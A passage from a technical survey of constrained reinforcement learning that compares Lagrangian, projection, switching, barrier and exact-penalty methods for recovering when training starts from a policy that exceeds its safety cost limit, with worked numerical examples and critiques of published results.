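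Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the multiplier as a memory of past violations. The update rule makes this exact. Unless the maximum has come into play, the excess costs in the first K updates add up to

c₀ + c₁ + … + c_(K−1) = (λ_K − λ₀)/η.

If holding the limit requires a multiplier of 2 and η is 0.01, a run that starts with λ at zero accumulates a total excess of 200 before λ reaches 2. That could mean ten batches of episodes that average 20 above the limit, or forty that average 5. Because λ rises only when the policy exceeds the limit, some early harm is unavoidable when λ starts too low.

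The policy also needs time to respond to a change in the multiplier. In a small example that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran with a primal-dual method, the multiplier had risen enough by about iteration 382,000 to make a different policy best, but the policy did not switch until about iteration 390,000. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, which made the violations larger.

In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise the Lagrangian method because it acts only after a violation and its multiplier responds late. This fairly describes training that starts in violation with λ = 0. They also claim that the penalty is zero whenever the policy meets the constraint, but this applies to a penalty that depends only on the current cost. An accumulated multiplier usually stays positive for some time after the policy reaches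 the limit, which is why it overshoots.

### The starting price and its learning rate

The formula for the total excess suggests that starting with a higher multiplier or raising it faster would reduce early violations. Doubling η halves the excess that the run must accumulate before λ reaches a given value. However, OmniSafe warns that a high learning rate can reduce the agent's reward, just as a high initial multiplier can.

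When training starts in violation, the ideal initial multiplier is close to the value that the final policy will need. Nobody knows that value in advance, and it depends on the units of reward as well as on the task. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the multiplier needed to hold the same limit also rises tenfold, and at the same η the run accumulates ten times as much excess before reaching it.

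Experiments by Tessler and colleagues show how hard it is to choose a fixed multiplier by hand. They limited the average motor torque of six simulated robots to 25% and compared an adaptive multiplier with fixed values of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. On the swimming robot, a fixed multiplier of 100 cut torque to 2.4% but earned a reward of only 11.7, while the adaptive multiplier earned 72.7 with 24% torque. On the humanoid, no fixed multiplier met the limit, and the largest produced the most torque, 30.5%, while the adaptive multiplier brought torque to 24.3%.

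Some of the results also count against the adaptive method. It finished slightly above the limit on three of the six robots, with 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. On the two-legged walker, PPO with no penalty already met the limit at 24.6% and earned a reward of about 3,364, while the adaptive method earned about 592 and ended at 25.2%. A penalty that comes on during training can therefore do worse than no penalty on both reward and the constraint.

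The order of the two updates matters too. OmniSafe's text places the multiplier update after the policy update, but its outline of the PPO code puts it first. Suppose the initial policy exceeds the safety limit by 35, η is 0.035 and λ starts at 0.001. Under the formula, updating the multiplier first raises λ to about 1.2 before the policy changes. In the opposite order, the first policy update optimises almost entirely for reward. The increase in the library may differ from the formula because the code passes the gradient to a general-purpose optimiser that can rescale it.

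### Zero duality gap

A Lagrangian method searches for a suitable multiplier λ ≥ 0 instead of solving the constrained problem directly. In general, this can give the wrong answer. Let F(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian L that any policy can reach for a given λ. F(λ) is never below the best feasible return, and the dual problem is to find the λ that minimises it. The duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best feasible return.

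Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. Returns are not concave functions of the policy, so the proof uses the policy's occupation measure, which records how often, with discounting, the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Reward and cost are linear in this measure, and the set of possible measures is convex. Therefore, for any weighted average of two policies' rewards and costs, some policy achieves that average. This makes the best return a concave function of the limit, which implies a zero gap under these assumptions.

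Neural networks cannot represent every policy, so a small duality gap can return. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within an error of ε, summed over actions in the worst state, the lost value is at most (B₀ + λB)ε/(1 − γ). Here B₀ and B bound the reward and cost of a single step, and λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With both bounds equal to 1, λ = 2, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 3, when the highest possible return is 100. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that networks typically output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so they may not come this close to every policy.

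The gap may also reopen when the agent must allow for uncertainty about its environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability could lie anywhere in a range. The gap in that example is positive, but it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

The convergence bound for dual descent supports the claim that the method needs no feasible start. To bring the dual value within a chosen accuracy a, on top of fixed errors from the network, the training algorithm and the step size, Paternain and colleagues need at most

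K ≤ (λ₀ − λ*)² / (2ηa)

multiplier updates, where λ* is the best price. The first policy does not appear in the bound at all. What counts is how far the first price is from the right one.

The theorem does not depend on the initial policy because it assumes that the agent nearly solves a full reinforcement learning problem at every value of λ. The algorithm starts at λ = 0, so it first trains a policy for reward alone, ignoring the constraint. The bound also applies to F(λ) rather than to the cost of the current policy, so λ can come close to its optimal value while the current policy still violates the limit.

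### The assumption behind convergence to a feasible policy

Tessler and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the policy and the multiplier converge to a point where the policy itself is feasible. The central assumption is that every local minimum of the expected cost is feasible, meaning that if no small change to the policy can lower the cost, the policy must already be within the limit.

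If the policy's cost stayed above the limit, the multiplier would keep rising until cost dominated the objective. Training could then settle only at a local minimum of cost, and by assumption every such minimum is feasible.

Tessler and colleagues call this assumption the minimal requirement for a gradient method to find a feasible solution. But it excludes the robot whose route clips two groups of hazards, because that robot is stuck at a local minimum where the cost exceeds the limit.

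CPO's recovery steps would also need something close to this assumption to work. If lowering cost always leads to a feasible policy, then steps that only lower cost should reach one too, given accurate gradients and small enough steps. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a Lagrangian method to escape where CPO gets stuck. A Lagrangian method might still escape in practice, because the reward gradient can move the policy away from a bad minimum while λ is moderate, but this effect weakens as λ grows.

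Tessler and colleagues illustrate a related condition in a second theorem with a robot that can always satisfy a torque limit by applying no torque. The assumption is easiest to believe for passive constraints like this one. Staying upright is a harder case, because if a robot falls in every episode, there may be no small change to its movements that would keep it on its feet.

The proof also requires the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy, with the ratio of the multiplier's learning rate to the policy's shrinking to zero. A slow multiplier gives the policy time to adapt to each multiplier value, but it also lengthens the period during which the multiplier is too low, which conflicts with the aim of limiting early harm. The theorem does not bound the length of that period.

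### Why an average can hide violations

Many convergence guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to the average of all policies in a run. Such guarantees come from the multiplier update, which implies that the average excess cost over K updates is at most (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK). If the multiplier stays bounded, this upper limit shrinks towards zero as training continues, whatever the first policy was.

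If four successive policies have costs of 45, 7, 45 and 7 under a limit of 25, their excess costs are +20, −18, +20 and −18, which average only 1. But half the policies exceed the limit by 20, and a run that stopped after the third would return a policy that does so. If negative excesses count as zero, so that they don't cancel the positive ones, the average violation is (20 + 0 + 20 + 0)/4 = 10.

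After a violating start, a long stretch of over-caution can hide the early violations in the same way, at the expense of later reward.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual guarantee, which is that after enough iterations, a mixture of all the policies so far comes within a chosen error of the best feasible return and of the limit. This guarantee applies to, among others, the natural policy gradient primal-dual method that Ding and colleagues introduced in 2020. Using the mixture means storing every policy and drawing one at random. If training started in violation of the constraint, the draw can return the first policy, which violates it. Practitioners normally keep the last policy instead, which the guarantee does not cover.

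Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the problem is not just a weakness of the proofs. In their example, an agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. From the base it has to move to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability.

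No choice of multipliers makes this policy the only optimal one. If both sites' multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can. If one site's multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays at that site for good. If both multipliers are exactly 1, every policy scores the same. In the experiments, the method kept switching between unsuitable policies, and the agent met the requirement only on average over time.

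The remedy is to give the policy the multiplier as an extra input and to keep updating the multiplier after training. If a strictly feasible policy exists and the estimates are unbiased, the agent's long-run behaviour then satisfies the constraints with probability one. This makes the switching reliable, but the agent still violates the constraints in some periods and compensates in others, which is acceptable for a quota of visits but much less so for a limit on collisions.

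### Guarantees for the final policy

More recent theory concerns the last policy itself, known as the last iterate. The table reproduces Lu and colleagues' comparison of results for problems with a finite number of states and actions. The middle columns show how the number of policy gradient evaluations grows as the allowed error shrinks.

| Result | Growth with 1/error | Effect of halving the error | Main conditions |
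|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, 2023 | sixth power | 64 times the work | one constraint; every state must be a possible starting state |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | tenth power | 1,024 times the work | episodes of fixed length |
| Lu and colleagues, basic method | fifth power | 32 times the work | several constraints allowed |
| Lu and colleagues, accurate first policy | power 3.5 | about 11 times the work | first policy close to the best one for the starting price |

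The method of Lu and colleagues makes two changes. It adds a small bonus for random behaviour, so that each price has exactly one best policy, which removes ties like those in the site-visiting example. It also shrinks the multiplier slightly at every update. In the notation used for the ordinary update, the second change is

λ ← max(0, (1 − ημ)λ + η(J_C − d)),

where μ is a small positive number. The effect of old violations on the price now fades, so a large early excess does not weigh on the policy for as long. There is a cost to this. When the price stops changing at a positive value, the excess equals μλ, so the policy settles slightly above the limit unless μ is very small.

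The fastest rate in the table requires an initial policy close to the best one for the starting Lagrange multiplier, including the entropy bonus. That policy need not be feasible. If the multiplier starts at zero, preparing the policy means training for reward while ignoring the safety constraint. The theorem therefore allows a start in violation, and meeting its condition may even require a worse violation before the multiplier starts to change.

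The general form of their algorithm also ends by retraining a policy from the original starting point with the final Lagrange multiplier. In a simulator, this only takes more computation. A physical robot would start out violating the constraint a second time, though with a multiplier that is roughly right from the beginning.

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) replaces the changing multiplier with a penalty method and proves that the last policy converges on a related exploration problem. On a simulated cart and pole, the penalty method's late policies met the constraint more consistently than those of a primal-dual method across 2,500 checkpoints from five seeds. The number of samples the penalty method needs grows with the sixth power of 1/error.

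These guarantees all concern the end of training and leave the first phase of a violating start open.

### Damping the multiplier

In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel treated the oscillation as a control problem. Engineers often steer a system with a PID controller, whose proportional, integral and derivative terms respond to the current error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing. The ordinary multiplier update uses only the sum of past errors, so it is pure integral control.

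A simplified model shows why this oscillates. Suppose that near the limit the cost falls in proportion to how far the multiplier is above the right price λ*:

dc/dt = −a(λ − λ*), dλ/dt = ηc.

Combining the two gives d²c/dt² = −aηc, the equation of a spring without friction. The excess cost oscillates above and below zero indefinitely, and a larger η only makes it oscillate faster.

The version of the PID rule that Spoor and colleagues use is

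λ = max(0, K_P c + K_I I + K_D ∂).

I is the running sum of excess costs, which cannot fall below zero, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. With K_P and K_D set to zero, the rule reduces to the ordinary update. Adding the proportional term to the simplified model gives

d²c/dt² = −aK_P dc/dt − aK_I c.

The new term acts like friction, and the swings die out.

The proportional term works well when training starts in violation of the constraint. It penalises the whole excess from the first batch of data, without waiting for violations to accumulate, and it disappears as the policy reaches the limit, when the accumulated penalty would cause an overshoot. The derivative term contributes less to the initial recovery because it is zero whenever the cost is falling. It is more useful against a sudden later rise, like the one Achiam and colleagues saw when the ant learned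 to run.

According to Spoor and colleagues, the 2020 work found that training was more stable with the PID rule than with the ordinary update, and examined the effects of the three coefficients separately. It also introduced a policy gradient that does not depend on the scale of the rewards, which addresses the problem of multipliers changing with the units.

### The 2025 study of multiplier behaviour

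Spoor and colleagues tested these ideas on four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer suite similar to Safety Gym. In all four, the Point robot had to keep its cost within 25. For each task, they trained PPO at 25 fixed values of the multiplier λ, with ten seeds and 10 million steps per run, and recorded return and cost over the last 5% of training. They then compared the best fixed value with the ordinary adaptive update, which started from λ = 0.001.

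The best fixed multiplier differed from task to task, and return dropped when the multiplier was higher than necessary. The adaptive multiplier matched the best fixed one on Circle1 and Goal1 and produced more reward on the other two tasks, Button1 and Push1.

With the best fixed multiplier, return rose gradually and the agent behaved more cautiously throughout, whereas with the adaptive multiplier the agent first pursued reward and then reduced its constraint violations. Spoor and colleagues attribute the adaptive runs' higher returns to this difference. If they are right, tolerating early violations helps the agent find a better final policy, in addition to making the method convenient.

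That is some of the best direct evidence for the approach, but it comes from four tasks with one simple robot and similar collision-avoidance rules. The runs on Push1 had not fully converged. A pretrained policy might also benefit less, because it has already gone through the phase of pursuing reward.

A second experiment, with six seeds, compared the ordinary update with a rule that had proportional and integral terms but no derivative term. The multiplier moved more smoothly under the second rule, but this did not always reduce violations. After the cost first fell to the limit, the share of training steps in violation was 44.7% under the ordinary update and 17.3% under the smoother rule on Circle1, and 20.8% and 2.2% on Push1. On Button1 the share was slightly higher under the smoother rule, at 26.6% compared with 24.4%. On Goal1 it was 47.3% under the ordinary update, while under the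 smoother rule the cost never fell to the limit.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of damping. Both coefficients in the second rule were 0.0001, while the ordinary update had a learning rate of 0.035. With an excess of 30, the integral term adds only 0.003 to the Lagrange multiplier at each update, so 1,000 updates raise it by 3. The second rule may have failed on Goal1 because the multiplier grew too slowly. Because the coefficients are equal, the proportional term also becomes small relative to the integral term after a few dozen updates. Spoor and colleagues tested only this setting and conclude that PID control needs careful tuning of its own.

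Their measure covers training only from the point where the cost first reaches the limit, so it omits the period that matters most when training starts in violation of the constraint. A method could take a very long time to reach the limit and still score well.

Spoor and colleagues suggest keeping the best-performing policy from the training run instead of the last one. This removes the need to store a mixture of policies and the risk of stopping at the wrong point in an oscillation. But the chosen policy needs to be tested on new episodes, because when many policies are near the limit, the one with the best recorded return and an acceptable recorded cost may have met the limit only by luck in that batch of episodes.

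## Methods designed to start from a violating policy

When training starts far above the limit, CPO takes recovery steps that ignore reward, and a Lagrangian method lets violations continue until its multiplier has risen. Some researchers think algorithms can avoid this trade-off by including recovery from the outset. In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) name initialisation and approximation error as reasons why trust-region methods produce infeasible policies. They want a single update rule that works both above and below the limit. Belouadah and colleagues also designed their Lagrangian variant, CSPO, to recover from violations. Another option is to begin with a loose limit and tighten it during training, but this changes the optimisation problem rather than the update rule.

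### Projection

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. The first is an ordinary trust-region step that raises reward and ignores cost. If the resulting policy's predicted cost exceeds the limit, the second step replaces it with the nearest policy whose predicted cost meets the limit. The distance can be KL divergence or Euclidean distance between parameters.

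With KL divergence, the complete update is

Δθ = √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g − max(0, (c + r√(2δ/q)) / s) H⁻¹b,

where q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b, as before. The term c + r√(2δ/q) is the predicted excess after the reward step. If it is positive, the update can be rearranged as

Δθ = −(c/s) H⁻¹b + √(2δ/q) H⁻¹(g − (r/s)b).

CPO's ordinary update has the same two parts, one to remove the predicted excess and one to raise reward. CPO shortens the second part to keep the whole update inside the trust region, and switches to recovery steps if the first part alone would leave it. Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization takes both parts at full length, so its update has a solution for any excess, provided b is not zero.

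The update can therefore leave the trust region. The first part of the update uses c²/(2s) of divergence. For the Point robot with an excess of c = 35 and s = 800, that is about 0.77, or 77 times the normal allowance of δ = 0.01. CPO would cover a similar distance in about nine updates, collecting new data after each one. The projection method covers it in one update, using data from the original policy and no line search to check the result.

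Yang and colleagues prove two bounds for the KL version. If the current policy is feasible, Theorem 3.1 gives the same bounds on cost and lost reward as CPO's two propositions. If the current policy violates the limit, Theorem 3.2 replaces δ in both bounds with δ + c²/(2s). For cost, the result is

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2(δ + c²/(2s))) γε / (1 − γ)².

The bound worsens as c grows because the projection has to move the policy further, and the surrogate becomes less reliable with distance. In the Point robot example, the error term is almost nine times as large as it would be for a feasible policy with the same ε.

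Unlike CPO's Proposition 2, this theorem covers updates from a policy that exceeds the constraint limit by any amount. However, the proof approximates the length of the projection in a way that is accurate only when the excess is small, so the theorem is least reliable when training starts far above the limit.

The proof of the reward bound also has a gap. It reuses the argument for feasible policies, which assumes that the predicted change in reward is never negative. From a violating policy, that change is

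√(2δ/q) (q − r²/s) − cr/s,

which is negative when reward and cost rise together and c is large. The omission makes little difference to the size of the bound. With γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the stated error term is at least 28 times the largest possible predicted loss. But the theorem should not be read as evidence that projection preserves reward.

The experiments used the Circle and Gather tasks and two traffic simulations. In one simulation, the agent controls traffic lights and must not keep any light red for more than seven seconds in a row. In the other, it controls autonomous vehicles at a bottleneck and must not slow human drivers for more than ten seconds. Yang and colleagues report 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods across the tasks. Their algorithm was the only one that learned to satisfy the constraint on every task.

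The small trust region gave projection an advantage. Every algorithm used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the 2017 CPO experiments. A CPO recovery step can reduce predicted cost by at most √(2δs), so the smaller δ cut this maximum by a factor of ten. The projection step removes the entire predicted excess regardless of δ.

The Euclidean version of the projection, which neither theorem covers, satisfied the constraints more reliably than the KL version, but its reward fluctuated. The KL version improved reward more steadily, although Yang and colleagues suggest that a poor estimate of H can send its correction in a bad direction.

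### Switching between reward and cost

In 2021, Tengyu Xu, Yingbin Liang and Guanghui Lan introduced constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO). At each iteration, the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost. If the estimate exceeds the limit by more than a small tolerance, the algorithm takes a step that lowers cost. Otherwise it takes a step that raises reward. The algorithm uses no Lagrange multiplier. Its switching rule comes from the switching subgradient method, which Boris Polyak published for convex problems in 1967.

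Xu and colleagues prove two convergence theorems that don't require a feasible first policy. The basic theorem shows that after T updates, both the shortfall in reward and the excess cost are at most of order 1/√T. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a separate parameter for each state–action pair, natural policy gradient steps and sufficiently accurate estimates of the returns. The second theorem allows wide two-layer neural networks but adds an approximation error.

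To see why, take any feasible policy π*. Let D_k be the KL divergence from π* to the policy at step k, averaged over the states that π* visits. With exact gradients and a step size α, each cost step satisfies

α(J_C(π_k) − J_C(π*)) ≤ D_k − D_(k+1) + α²G,

where G is a constant that depends on γ and on the largest possible cost. Since π* is feasible, the left side is at least αc_k. Each cost step therefore brings the policy closer to π*, unless the excess is already very small. Adding up the first K steps of a violating start gives

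c₀ + c₁ + … + c_(K−1) ≤ D₀/α + αGK.

This limits the total excess during recovery, which CPO's theory does not do. The initial policy matters only through D₀. Suppose there are four actions and π* always takes one particular safe action in each state. A uniformly random policy gives D₀ = ln 4, or about 1.4. A pretrained policy that takes the safe action once in a thousand times gives D₀ = ln 1,000, or about 6.9. In this analysis, a policy that strongly favours unsafe actions is therefore a worse starting point than an untrained one.

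The limit still allows the initial recovery to take up a fixed share of the run, however long the run is, because the step size and the tolerance both shrink in proportion to 1/√T to reach the 1/√T rate.

Averaged guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to a policy drawn at random from all past policies, so the draw may return the initial policy, which violates the constraint. CRPO avoids this by drawing only from iterations in which it took a reward step. If the cost estimates are accurate, all of these policies satisfy the constraint to within the tolerance.

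Far above the limit, CRPO and CPO behave similarly, as both take repeated steps that ignore reward. They differ closer to the limit. In the Point robot example, CPO returns to its ordinary update once the excess is 4 or less, while CRPO with a tolerance of 1 keeps ignoring reward until the excess falls to 1. CRPO may then alternate between reward steps and cost steps for the rest of training.

CRPO therefore has a stronger guarantee than CPO, even though its recovery step is no more sophisticated. The guarantee depends on every action probability having its own parameter, which prevents natural gradient steps from getting stuck at a poor local minimum of cost. These steps can get stuck in a neural network small enough to train, and CRPO would then keep trying to reduce cost and never return to improving reward.

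### Barriers and exact penalties

Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), from 2020, adds a logarithmic barrier to the reward:

J(π) + (1/t) log(d − J_C(π)), with t > 0.

As a feasible policy's cost J_C approaches the limit d, the logarithm of d − J_C falls towards minus infinity, which keeps the policy within the limit. Above the limit, d − J_C is negative and the logarithm is undefined. For example, if a Point robot averages 60 costly steps against a limit of 25, d − J_C is −35. The objective then has no value or gradient, so another method must first bring the cost below the limit.

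P3O, short for penalised proximal policy optimisation, appeared in 2022 and uses an exact penalty instead. As Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, present it, each update maximises

ΔJ − κ max(0, c + ΔJ_C)

within the trust region, where ΔJ and ΔJ_C are the predicted changes in reward and cost. The penalty is zero below the limit and grows in proportion to the excess above it, so the objective is defined for any starting policy.

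A penalty is "exact" if a finite coefficient κ can give the same solution as the constraint. The coefficient must be larger than λ*, the optimal multiplier for the constrained problem. A policy with excess c > 0 then has a penalised score, J − κc, below its Lagrangian value at λ*, J − λ*c. When the duality gap is zero, that value cannot exceed the best feasible return, so every violating policy scores below the best feasible one.

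Suppose λ* is 2, so that permitting one more unit of cost would raise the best achievable reward by two units. A κ of 3 is large enough, but with a κ of 1.5 a violating policy would score higher than the best feasible one, and at exactly 2 it can tie. Since λ* depends on the task and the units of reward, choosing κ poses the same problem as choosing an initial multiplier, except that any value above λ* is acceptable in principle.

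The theorem is less useful for a single update from a violating start. If the trust region contains no feasible policy, there is no constrained solution for the penalty to reproduce. As the update problem approaches infeasibility, CPO's multiplier grows without bound, so no fixed κ is large enough for every update. In practice, when the cost is far above its limit, P3O moves roughly in the direction H⁻¹(g − κb), like a Lagrangian method with its multiplier fixed at κ. The predicted cost falls from the first update if κ is above r/s. The exactness theorem gives no estimate of how long recovery will take.

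*ACPO* modifies CPO by adding the reward gradient to the recovery step, which gives a similar direction. For a direction H⁻¹(ωg − b) with a reward weight ω > 0, the predicted cost falls when ωr < s. A weight of 0.5 gives the same direction as a fixed multiplier of 2.

*ACPO* limits the long-run average cost per step, for which CPO's bound is useless because γ would have to equal 1. ACPO's bound replaces the powers of 1/(1 − γ) with a constant that depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting the process. The bound applies to any two policies, feasible or not, but it limits only the error in the predicted cost. It does not show that a mixed recovery step lowers the true cost, so the mixed direction is a heuristic.

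### An exact penalty with a guarantee from any start

Sun and colleagues combine an exact penalty with allowances for prediction error. The idealised version of their method, Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization (FCPO), searches over all policies for the one that maximises

L(π′) − E − σ max(0, L_C(π′) + E_C − d).

L and L_C are the surrogate reward and cost, E and E_C are worst-case allowances for their errors, and σ is the penalty coefficient. By Theorem 3, if σ is large enough, the violation never increases, regardless of the initial policy. Once the policy is feasible, it stays feasible and its reward never falls.

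As in CPO's idealised update, keeping the current policy is always an option, and it involves no prediction error. The best option must therefore score at least as well as the current policy, and its true score can be no worse than the cautious estimate. If σ is large enough, no gain in reward can outweigh extra violation.

This theorem does cover a violating start, but it guarantees only that the violation never increases, so the violation may never fall. A run that stayed 35 above the limit forever would be consistent with it. Sun and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they summarise it by writing that the algorithm "systematically improves the constraint violation".

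The guarantee also depends on searching over all policies. In the earlier example of the robot whose route clips two groups of hazards, any small change to its neural network raises the cost. Near such a local minimum, a small step raises reward in proportion to its length but raises cost only in proportion to the square of its length. For any finite σ, a small enough step therefore gains more reward than it loses to the penalty, so the violation can increase slightly. This breaks the guarantee, although it could help the robot leave a bad route.

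Sun and colleagues then replace the error allowances with a trust region, as CPO does. They bound this version's new cost by the sum of the limit, any predicted excess that remains after the update, and the same error term as CPO's. For example, if an update reduces the Point robot's predicted excess from 35 to 31, the bound is the limit plus 31 plus the error term. No theorem covers the final implementation used in the experiments, which combines PPO's clipped objective with alternating updates to the policy, a slack variable that absorbs the remaining violation, and a multiplier.

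In the main evaluation, FCPO's average cost was below the limit of 25 on six of eight Safety Gymnasium tasks and above it on PointGoal (29.8) and CarGoal (31.4). FCPO had the highest reward on every task. Its lead was most striking on the swimming robot, where it scored 147.4 and CPO scored 39.5. Varying σ between 5 and 40 made little difference, which suggests that FCPO is less sensitive to the choice of penalty than P3O.

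The reported CarCircle results for CPO and P3O are identical, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error. None of the experiments compares feasible and violating starting policies, so they do not test the property that motivated the method.

### Safe trust regions and hysteresis

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) places a barrier in the trust region instead of the objective. Its method, constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), measures the distance to a candidate policy as the KL divergence plus β times a second term, which becomes infinite when the candidate's predicted cost reaches the limit. Every policy in the trust region therefore has a predicted cost below the limit.

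A logarithmic barrier adds −x − log(1 − x) to the distance for a candidate that would use up a fraction x of the remaining margin. The added distance is 0.19 for half the margin, 1.4 for nine tenths, and infinite for all of it. If β = 1 and δ = 0.01, one update can use at most about 13% of the margin. The policy slows down as it approaches the limit, but the barrier does not change which policy is best because the reward objective is unchanged.

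A policy above the limit has no margin, so the distance is undefined and C-TRPO falls back on CPO's recovery step. Milosevic and colleagues found that runs with an unsafe first policy could get stuck at the limit. This may be because the distance formula allows only small cost increases when the margin is small. For example, if recovery under a limit of 25 ends at a cost of 24.5, the margin is 0.5 and the next update can raise the predicted cost by only about 0.07. A sampling error larger than the margin can also push the estimated cost above 25 and restart recovery.

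Their remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for entering and leaving recovery. Recovery begins when the cost exceeds the limit and ends only when the cost falls to a chosen fraction of the limit, 80% in their experiments. With a limit of 25, the cost must fall to 20 before recovery ends. The policy then has a margin of 5, and an update can raise the predicted cost by about 0.67.

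Reaching the extra margin takes more steps. If each recovery step removes 4 units, the Point robot needs ten steps to go from 60 to 20, none of which optimises reward. CPO needed eight such steps before returning to its ordinary update. The two additional steps matter less when the policy starts far above the limit, but a policy that starts at 26 barely exceeds the limit and still has to sacrifice reward until it is well below it.

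The theory covers only safe starts. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a continuous-time version of the update never leaves the safe set if it starts there, and that it converges to the best safe policy when the parameters can represent every policy. Hysteresis, a heuristic for the period before the policy becomes safe, has no comparable theorem.

C-TRPO was tested against nine other algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps each. It earned reward competitive with the leading methods, and its final policies were safe on average, while CPO's were not. Cost regret adds up the excess cost over training without letting safe periods cancel unsafe ones. C-TRPO's cost regret was similar to that of Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization. P3O had lower cost regret but earned less reward.

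Ablations suggest that the barrier and the hysteresis both reduce violations. But four of the eight tasks limit how fast a robot may move. An untrained robot probably moves too slowly to break such a limit, so those runs are better evidence about staying safe than about recovering from a bad start.

### Removing the separate recovery phase

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* comes from the same researchers and addresses C-TRPO's dependence on a recovery phase. It replaces the barrier with an exact penalty that applies everywhere. Let m = d − J_C be the margin, which is negative during a violation. Each update maximises

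ΔJ − κ max(0, ΔJ_C − min(m, wm)),

within a limit on KL divergence, with w between 0 and 1. Milosevic and colleagues set w to 0.05 in their experiments.

For a feasible policy with a margin of 10, wm is 0.5, so the penalty begins once the predicted cost rises by more than 0.5. This allowance shrinks as the policy approaches the limit, much as it does in C-TRPO. For a policy with an excess of 35, m is −35 and wm is −1.75. The smaller of the two is −35, so the method penalises the full predicted excess and its objective becomes the same as P3O's. The reward gradient stays in the update throughout.

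The proof that the penalty reproduces the barrier applies only when the current policy has a positive margin. When the policy is above the limit, the update is well defined but is not guaranteed to bring the policy back. The behaviour depends on κ, as it does for P3O. Milosevic and colleagues state that their penalty permits unsafe policies during training, which they consider acceptable when only the final policy has to be safe.

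Their benchmark again had eight tasks and a cost limit of 25. With the penalty coefficient κ set to 30, the final cost was within the limit on six tasks, but it was 37.9 on PointGoal and 53.4 on CarButton. Of the methods compared, only the Lagrangian method with a PID rule met the limit on CarButton, and its average reward was −1.2. C-TRPO, which has a cost-only recovery phase, finished CarButton at a cost of 34.0. The method that keeps reward in the update therefore had a larger final violation than C-TRPO on that task, but the two differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to recovery alone.

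### A three-tier rule for rare high costs

A stricter constraint can make a start count as violating even when the average cost is acceptable. Tangri and Calliess limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds d. They enforce this through Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability using only the mean cost μ and the standard deviation σ of the cost. (This σ is unrelated to FCPO's penalty coefficient.) If the permitted probability is p, the condition is

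B = (1/p − 1)σ² − (d − μ)² ≤ 0, with μ ≤ d.

For p = 0.02, the factor 1/p − 1 is 49, so the mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. A policy with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 4 easily meets an ordinary limit of 25, but under this condition the limit would have to be at least 43.

The update rule has three tiers:

- If no policy in the trust region has a predicted mean cost within the limit, the algorithm lowers the mean as far as it can.
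- If the mean can meet the limit but the Cantelli condition cannot yet hold, it lowers B while keeping the predicted mean within the limit.
- If both conditions can hold, it maximises reward subject to them.

A policy that starts far above the limit would normally pass through the tiers in that order. The order matters because, when the mean μ is above the limit d, raising μ further increases (d − μ)² and so makes B smaller. An algorithm that only tried to lower B could therefore make the policy more dangerous.

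The full violation bound applies only to the reward-maximising tier. In the middle tier, the theory bounds how far the mean can exceed the limit. In the first tier, which applies when the starting policy badly violates the constraint, it guarantees only that the mean rises by no more than the worst-case prediction error. This guarantee is as weak as the one for CPO's recovery step and does not ensure that the policy will ever reach the next tier.

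Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three tasks with p = 0.02 and 30 seeds. They counted a run as reliable if its average violation probability over the second half of training was at most 2%. All runs were reliable on a walking task with a battery budget, and 87% were reliable on each of two navigation tasks. CPO, using the violation probability directly as its cost, reached 0%, 0% and 7% on the same tasks. CPO earned more reward on all three, including 203 compared with 81 on the walking task.

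On the walking task and one navigation task, every run violated the Cantelli condition on average during the second half of training, although most still met the 2% target. The condition is conservative, so a policy can fail it and still be within the true probability limit. This margin helps when estimates are noisy, but it also means the algorithm can keep giving up reward to satisfy the condition when the policy is already within the true limit.

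## How quickly each approach gets under the limit and what reward it gives up

A two-parameter example is enough to compare the update rules step by step. It also shows which quantities an experiment would need to measure. Few published experiments measure them when training starts in violation of the constraint.

### One example for all the methods

This example uses a policy with two parameters, where reward and cost are both linear in the parameters. Raising the first parameter by one unit adds 1 to the reward and 3 to the cost, while raising the second adds 4 only to the cost, so the reward gradient is g = (1, 0) and the cost gradient is b = (3, 4). H is the identity matrix, so a trust region with δ = 0.01 is a circle of radius √(2δ) ≈ 0.141. The initial excess cost is 5, and rewards are relative to the starting policy. In the earlier notation, q = 1, r = 3 and s = 25.

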